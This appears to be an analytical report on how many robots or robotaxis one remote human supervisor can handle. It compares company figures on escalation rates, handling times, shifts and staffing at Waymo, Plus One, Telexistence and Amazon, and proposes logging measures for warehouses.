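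Even a known request rate can go out of date quickly. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the cars had got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. A staffing ratio based on the 2022 interactions might not suit the ones that remain.

### Response times, shifts and breaks

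According to Waymo's letter, the average time between a car's request and an agent's answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time to send the data and review the situation. The company doesn't give a more exact average or a figure for the slowest answers. During the blackout, some answers took much longer than the average.

Waymo gives typical one-way transmission delays of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Markey's office considers the difference a safety risk. When a car is waiting for an answer, that extra tenth of a second matters little compared with several seconds of human thought or several minutes in a queue. Delay matters more when a person steers a vehicle remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

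Four of the companies described their agents' working hours in some detail:

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and additional breaks away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours, daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work | Two 15-minute breaks, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
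| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including a night shift | Agents can log out when tired; no schedule given |

May Mobility's agents take regular breaks whether or not they notice that they are tired. Waymo encourages agents to log out if they feel fatigued, and its software then reassigns their work. Logging out is easy on a quiet night with dozens of colleagues on duty, but it would be harder for a lone warehouse supervisor. She might also misjudge how well she was coping, as some participants did in the experiment by Bahodi and colleagues.

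Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time. It withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. Waymo's unpublished performance records could show whether agents make more errors late in a shift or when the queue is long, which is the evidence missing from the Austin case.

Zoox describes the most direct protection against overload. It monitors how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Zoox does not say in its letter how busy agents must be before it takes these steps, or how often it has taken them.

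### Limits on the number of cars per agent

Senator Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, so no federal rule limits how many cars an agent may cover. He has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

A fixed limit on cars per agent would be simple to enforce, but it would treat a car that needs help once a day the same as one that needs it every ten minutes. It also might not prevent a backlog like San Francisco's, where requests rose suddenly at 5 p.m. without a sudden rise in the number of cars.

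San Francisco asked California's regulators to require self-driving car companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and to update the plans as the fleets grow. Companies would also have to test the plans with public agencies, including in road exercises if an agency requests them. A warehouse could run a similar test by having all its robots send a request at once on a quiet day, then timing how long the supervisor takes to answer them all and checking how many answers were right.

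## Reports from warehouses and robot-stocked shops

Companies that run robots in warehouses and shops have published some of the figures that determine a supervisor's workload, but seldom all of them for one site. A company may report how many robots one person covers, or how often the robots succeed, but not how long each intervention takes. Most of the figures come from firms that sell robots or remote supervision. With a few assumptions, readers can still use them to work out the conditions under which one person could keep up.

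### Twenty robots and an hour between interventions

In Plus One Robotics' account of a crew chief's day, the narrator claims to control "20 or more robots simultaneously". In practice, each arm picks by itself, and the crew chief answers requests one at a time by clicking on still pictures. The company doesn't say how often those 20 robots send requests, or whether 20 is typical or a maximum.

In June 2026, Christina Gomez-Terry, the company's vice president of operations, told Robotics & Automation News that engineers should design a system from the start to run for at least an hour before it needs human intervention. Her figure is a design aim for mean time between failures, a measure of reliability, so crew chiefs may receive requests more often.

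Suppose each of 20 robots does escalate once an hour. The supervisor's workload then depends entirely on handling time:

| Handling time | Work per hour from 20 robots | People needed | Robots that would fill one person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 0.03 | 600 |
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.17 | 120 |
| 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.67 | 30 |
| 10 minutes | 200 minutes | 3.3 | 6 |

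Doubling the time it takes to handle each escalation adds as much work as doubling the number of robots. But handling times probably vary more than fleet sizes. A 10-minute repair takes a hundred times as long as a 6-second click, while one supervisor is unlikely to have a hundred times as many robots as another. A claim of 20 robots per person therefore means little without a handling time.

Longer escalations also make other robots wait longer, even when the supervisor is no busier. She would be busy half the time with either 60 robots and 30-second escalations or three robots and 10-minute escalations. If the robots keep working while they wait, the queueing formula gives a mean wait of 30 seconds in the first case and 10 minutes in the second.

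Requests can also be far more frequent than one an hour when a system is new. Suay and colleagues describe a Plus One installation that started with software trained on about 9,000 images. Over 15 weeks it made about 36,000 pick attempts, of which about 23,000, or 64%, led to a request for human help. The workload was still light because the system made so few picks. At 6 seconds each, the requests would have taken about 38 hours over the whole period. But if the arm had worked at 25 picks a minute whenever it was not waiting for an answer, its requests would have taken about 60% of one crew chief's time.

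The engineers then retrained the software on the crew chiefs' answers. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds items, rose from 0.58 to 0.82 on the new images. The engineers don't report how much the number of requests fell.

One person could cover 20 arms only if the arms needed help with a much smaller share of picks. At 25 picks a minute each, 20 arms make 30,000 picks an hour. A crew chief who spends 6 seconds on each request and is busy at most 70% of the time can answer up to 420 requests an hour, or 1.4% of those picks. A ratio of 20 to one is therefore plausible for a system that needs help with about one pick in a hundred, but not for a new one like the installation that Suay and colleagues describe. A firm that opens a second site with unfamiliar goods may at first need more supervisors there than its experience at the first site suggests.

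### Clicking, steering and walking

Some faults need a physical repair, not a judgment about a picture. Gomez-Terry gave the example of a hose that tears after half a million cycles, in a different place each time, so engineers cannot reproduce the failure in a laboratory. At 25 picks a minute, an arm reaches half a million cycles in about 333 hours. If hoses typically last that long, a fleet of 20 arms would have a hose tear about every 17 hours of running, or roughly every two shifts. A crew chief may see that an arm has lost suction, but someone in the building has to replace the hose.

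A few cases like this can make up most of a supervisor's work if she handles them herself. Suppose 20 robots escalate once an hour each, and nine in ten escalations take 30 seconds while the tenth takes 10 minutes. She is then busy 48% of the time, and the long cases make up more than two-thirds of her work. The mean wait is about 3 minutes, because a request that arrives during a long repair waits for her to finish. If she instead spends 30 seconds passing each long case to a colleague, she is busy 17% of the time and the mean wait falls to about 3 seconds.

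Plus One's crew chiefs pass such cases to local staff, which keeps the crew chiefs' own handling times short. Local staff still spend the 10 minutes, but the ratio of robots to crew chiefs doesn't include these workers.

At other companies, remote staff steer the machines, which probably takes longer than clicking on a picture. At Symbotic, which makes warehouse robots that carry cases of goods, a remote operator can guide a robot's movements along ten axes to slide a case onto a shelf or into the robot's own bay. The operator needs live video from the robot's cameras and data on the forces in its motors. DC Velocity also describes Phantom Auto, whose drivers used live video to operate forklifts from an office cubicle. A driver cannot help another machine while steering a forklift.

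Answering a robot remotely can save a lot of time when the alternative is walking to it. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* describes a clothing retailer whose staff had been shutting down its robots to straighten packages by hand. The retailer was losing time to the repeated stops and starts, so it brought in Plus One's crew chiefs to reduce them. This is a supplier's success story, so it is weak evidence of how much time other warehouses would save.

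ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* lists Ocado, Pickle Robot, Nomagic and Nimble Robotics among the firms besides Plus One that use remote human help. Any comparison of how many robots each supervisor handles at these firms would have to separate supervisors who help with a click from those who steer the robot.

### Drinks in Tokyo, operators in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock refrigerated drinks shelves from the back rooms of convenience stores. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the company's processors, the robot moves along a track, scans the shelves with cameras and works out which drinks are running low. A separate part of the software looks for drinks that have fallen over or off the shelf. When something goes wrong, a remote operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and takes control of the arm.

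According to *VR Operator*, a 2023 Telexistence job advertisement for staff in Makati, Metro Manila, operators take control of robots and also check that all the robots are working, watch stock levels, order restocking and pass technical faults to a repair team. Like a warehouse supervisor, an operator therefore has to notice robots that have stopped working without reporting it.

The best-known staffing figures come from an October 2025 report by the news outlet Rest of World. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* reports that about 60 people in a Manila office building monitored and controlled robots in more than 300 shops, with monitoring around the clock. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* adds that each worker manages up to 50 robots at once and that the robots falter about 4% of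 the time. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* gives about 50 takeovers in an eight-hour shift, each lasting up to 5 minutes. These accounts all retell the same report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the numbers.

### Four per cent of what?

The workload of an operator with 50 robots depends heavily on what the 4% measures. Aruco, a French website, interprets it as the share of situations in which a person has to take over. NVIDIA says a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If each drink counts as one situation, 50 robots would handle 50,000 a day and need help with 2,000, or about 83 an hour. At one minute each, that is 83 minutes of work an hour, an offered load of 1.4, so a single operator could not keep up.

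Holistic News instead says that the robots work autonomously 96% of the time. If each robot needs a person for the other 4% of every day, 50 robots need two people on average, a load of 2. But the robots may not be restocking all day. The Robot Report says each robot replaces one to three hours of human labour a day. If a robot works as fast as a person and needs help for 4% of three hours, 50 robots need a total of 6 hours of help a day, a load of 0.25.

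NVIDIA reported in 2022 that the system restocks drinks automatically more than 98% of the time. Its announcement concerned an earlier model of the robot, so the two success rates may both have been right when they were published. It may also be that 2% of drinks took up 4% of the robots' working time, since recovering a fallen bottle takes longer than placing one.

| Assumption for 50 robots | Takeovers per hour | Offered load |
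|---|---|---|
| 4% of drinks, 1 minute each | 83 | 1.4 |
| 2% of drinks, 1 minute each | 42 | 0.7 |
| 4% of all hours | Unknown | 2.0 |
| 4% of three working hours a day | Unknown | 0.25 |
| 50 takeovers per shift, 5 minutes each | 6 | 0.52 |

The last row uses the reported number of takeovers and the longest reported duration. That leaves the operator 230 minutes in a shift for everything else, or less than 5 minutes for each of 50 robots. This workload looks manageable, but in the first row the same operator would face 667 takeovers in eight hours instead of 50, and the two rows are hard to reconcile.

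One possible explanation is the number of staff. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* reports a fleet of over 300 robots. If all 60 workers were on duty at once, each would have about five robots. If 60 was the whole workforce, spread evenly over three shifts, each would have about 15. Either way, 50 robots per worker would be a maximum rather than an average. With five robots each, a 4% failure rate for drinks would produce about 67 takeovers per shift, fairly close to the reported 50 takeovers.

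This explanation fits the published numbers, but so do others. Many shops may restock fewer than 1,000 drinks a day, which would lower the number of takeovers. The robots may also correct some failures themselves. Telexistence (2025), announcing its partnership with the AI company Physical Intelligence, says only that its robots automate "the majority" of drink-restocking tasks. To show which explanation is right, Telexistence would have to publish the average number of robots per operator on duty, the number of takeovers and their average length. Outsiders still wouldn't know how long robots wait or how many fallen drinks go unnoticed.

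A shop can probably tolerate longer waits than a warehouse can. At a load of 0.52 and 5 minutes per takeover, the mean wait would be about 5 minutes if takeovers arrive at random and their lengths vary as in the simple queueing model. A shop may lose no sales in that time if one can has fallen over in a refrigerator. A picking arm stopped for that long would miss more than 130 picks before anyone attended to it.

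The work also has physical effects that people clicking on still pictures avoid. Aruco reports that some operators, who put on the headset about 50 times a day, complain of dizziness and vision problems. Rowel Atienza, a machine learning professor at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that the sudden change of surroundings can be exhausting. Fifty takeovers in eight hours is one about every 10 minutes, so an operator has little time to recover between them. If operators slow down or pause because they feel ill, a short trial could underestimate handling times at the end of a shift.

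In July 2024 Telexistence also began operating four robot arms and four automated forklifts at a SENKO logistics centre in Fukuoka, with remote monitoring to recover from errors. This would be closer to a warehouse supervisor's job than the shop work is, but the announcement doesn't include the number of people watching the machines or the number of errors.

### The "quarterback" at Tracy

IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), which draws on a visit by Business Insider, describes how Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, responds to stopped robots. Briana Brager, a process assistant whose role staff call the "quarterback", oversees robotic operations on site. She monitors the machines, and when one stops or a package gets stuck, she sends colleagues to deal with it.

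The site has about 200 Proteus robots, which move carts, plus robotic arms and other mobile robots. Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, a Swedish account of the same visit, adds that damaged goods, wrong labels and items with missing information need human judgment. Neither account gives the number of machines Brager covers or how long they stay stopped.

Tracy has 1.4 million square feet (about 130,000 square metres) of floor, which gives a rough idea of how far staff might walk. If that were a single square floor, each side would be about 360 metres long, and a walk along straight aisles between two random points would average about 240 metres, or 3 minutes. A building with several floors would have shorter aisles but would add stairs. Staff who stay near particular machines would walk less.

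Suppose 20 machines stop each hour. The coordinator spends 30 seconds on each one, and a colleague spends 3 minutes walking to it and 2 minutes clearing it. The coordinator is busy for 10 minutes of the hour, or 17% of the time. The walking and clearing add up to 100 minutes of work per hour, which requires at least two colleagues.

With two colleagues, a stopped machine waits an average of about 11 minutes for one to become free, and the whole stop lasts about 17 minutes. With three, the wait falls to about 1 minute and the stop to less than 7. These figures assume that stops happen at random, that clearing times vary widely and that the colleagues have no other work. The coordinator's workload is the same in both cases, so a manager who looked only at her response times would think that two colleagues were enough.

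If she had to clear the machines herself, she would need 110 minutes for every hour of stops. The floor staff that DC Velocity calls water spiders both watch for problems and clear them, for example by resetting a robot to its starting position. That can work in a small area with few stops, but a large site gains a lot from having someone stay at the screens.

Brager had two weeks of intensive training and then shadowed other staff. A fault that occurs once a month on average has about a 40% chance of appearing in any two weeks. New coordinators may therefore finish training without seeing some of the faults that Bainbridge worried about, unless trainers stage them.

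### Injury studies that leave out supervisors

We have no independent study of the stress, alert load or response times of people who supervise warehouse robots. Researchers and investigators have instead counted injuries among warehouse workers in general, most of whom handle goods.

A study in the journal *ILR Review* used data from Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. Total injuries would fall only if severe injuries had originally been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones. The researchers suggested that a faster pace of work might explain the rise in non-severe injuries. In iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*, Brian Greenwood, one of the researchers, said that robots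 will set the speed of operations, so workers may repeat the same movements more often.

Two other investigations point to high injury rates at Amazon. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher rates in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. An 18-month US Senate committee inquiry, which concluded in December 2024, found that Amazon's warehouses had 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The Senate figure doesn't separate warehouses with robots from those without, so it doesn't show how much the robots contributed.

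Amazon objects that the union reports rely on old data. It says that since 2019 it has cut its overall rate of recordable incidents by 43% and the rate of incidents that lead to lost working time by 70%. Those company-wide figures don't separate warehouses with robots from those without.

The studies are relevant to supervisors mainly because the suggested cause of the injuries, a pace set by robots, could affect supervisors too. A queue of requests can set how fast a supervisor decides, just as a robot that brings shelves to a worker can set how fast she lifts. Unlike a sprained wrist, which appears in an injury record, a hurried approval may leave no trace. Pressure on a coordinator could also lead to an injury to someone else, such as a colleague who hurries to reach into a jammed machine. To find this link, researchers would have to match injury records with the times and places of robot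 stoppages, and record each person's job.

### What a site would need to log

A warehouse could answer much of the question for itself, because its software already handles every request. Some of the measures exist in commercial products. Plus One Robotics' *Yonder*, the company's page about its supervision software, advertises a dashboard that tracks the time lost to walking to a robot, along with overall equipment effectiveness, a standard factory measure of productive time. Neither shows whether the supervisor's answers were right. A site would need at least four records:

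- Escalations per robot-hour. Twenty robots that run for 8 hours and send 160 requests have a rate of one per robot-hour. The log should include the cause of each request and the number in every ten minutes, so that a surge is visible.
- Handling times. The site should keep clicks, steering and floor repairs separate. For a floor repair, it should record when someone is sent, when that person arrives and when the robot restarts.
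- Longest waits. If 159 requests wait 5 seconds and one waits 20 minutes, the mean is only about 12 seconds. The log should show the longest wait in each shift and what the delay held up.
- Errors on planted test cases. The site mixes pictures with known right answers into the queue and counts the wrong responses, including needless refusals.

Recording the cause of each request can reduce the work as well as measure it. Gomez-Terry describes a warehouse with 16 lanes, one of them automated, where the robot exposes a problem with a type of parcel that affects all 16. People in the other lanes tend to work around the problem without reporting it. Once a manager can see from the log that one supplier's parcels cause many of the requests, the manager can ask the supplier to change the packaging.

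The site should also record how many robots each person supervised and how much of her time she spent on other duties. A manager could then compare errors in busy and quiet periods to see whether the 70% guideline fits that site's work.

The software must hold back the supervisor's answer to a planted case so that no robot acts on it. Planted cases must also be rare, because people find targets more easily when targets are common. In the earlier example shift, which had 13 bad cases among 672, adding three more would change the proportion only slightly.

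A supervisor who gets three test cases a shift will see 60 in 20 shifts. If she misses 18 of them, or 30%, her true miss rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 42%. That range is narrow enough to show that she catches more than half of such cases, but too wide to rank her against a colleague who missed 25%. Combining several supervisors' results would give a better estimate of the miss rate for the site.

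Test pictures cover only the problems that robots escalate. To measure how well a supervisor notices other problems, the site would have to stage some and time how long she takes to see them. For example, a colleague could place a parcel under a camera with its label facing down. If the supervisor never notices it, the site should record a miss and not leave it out of the average response time.
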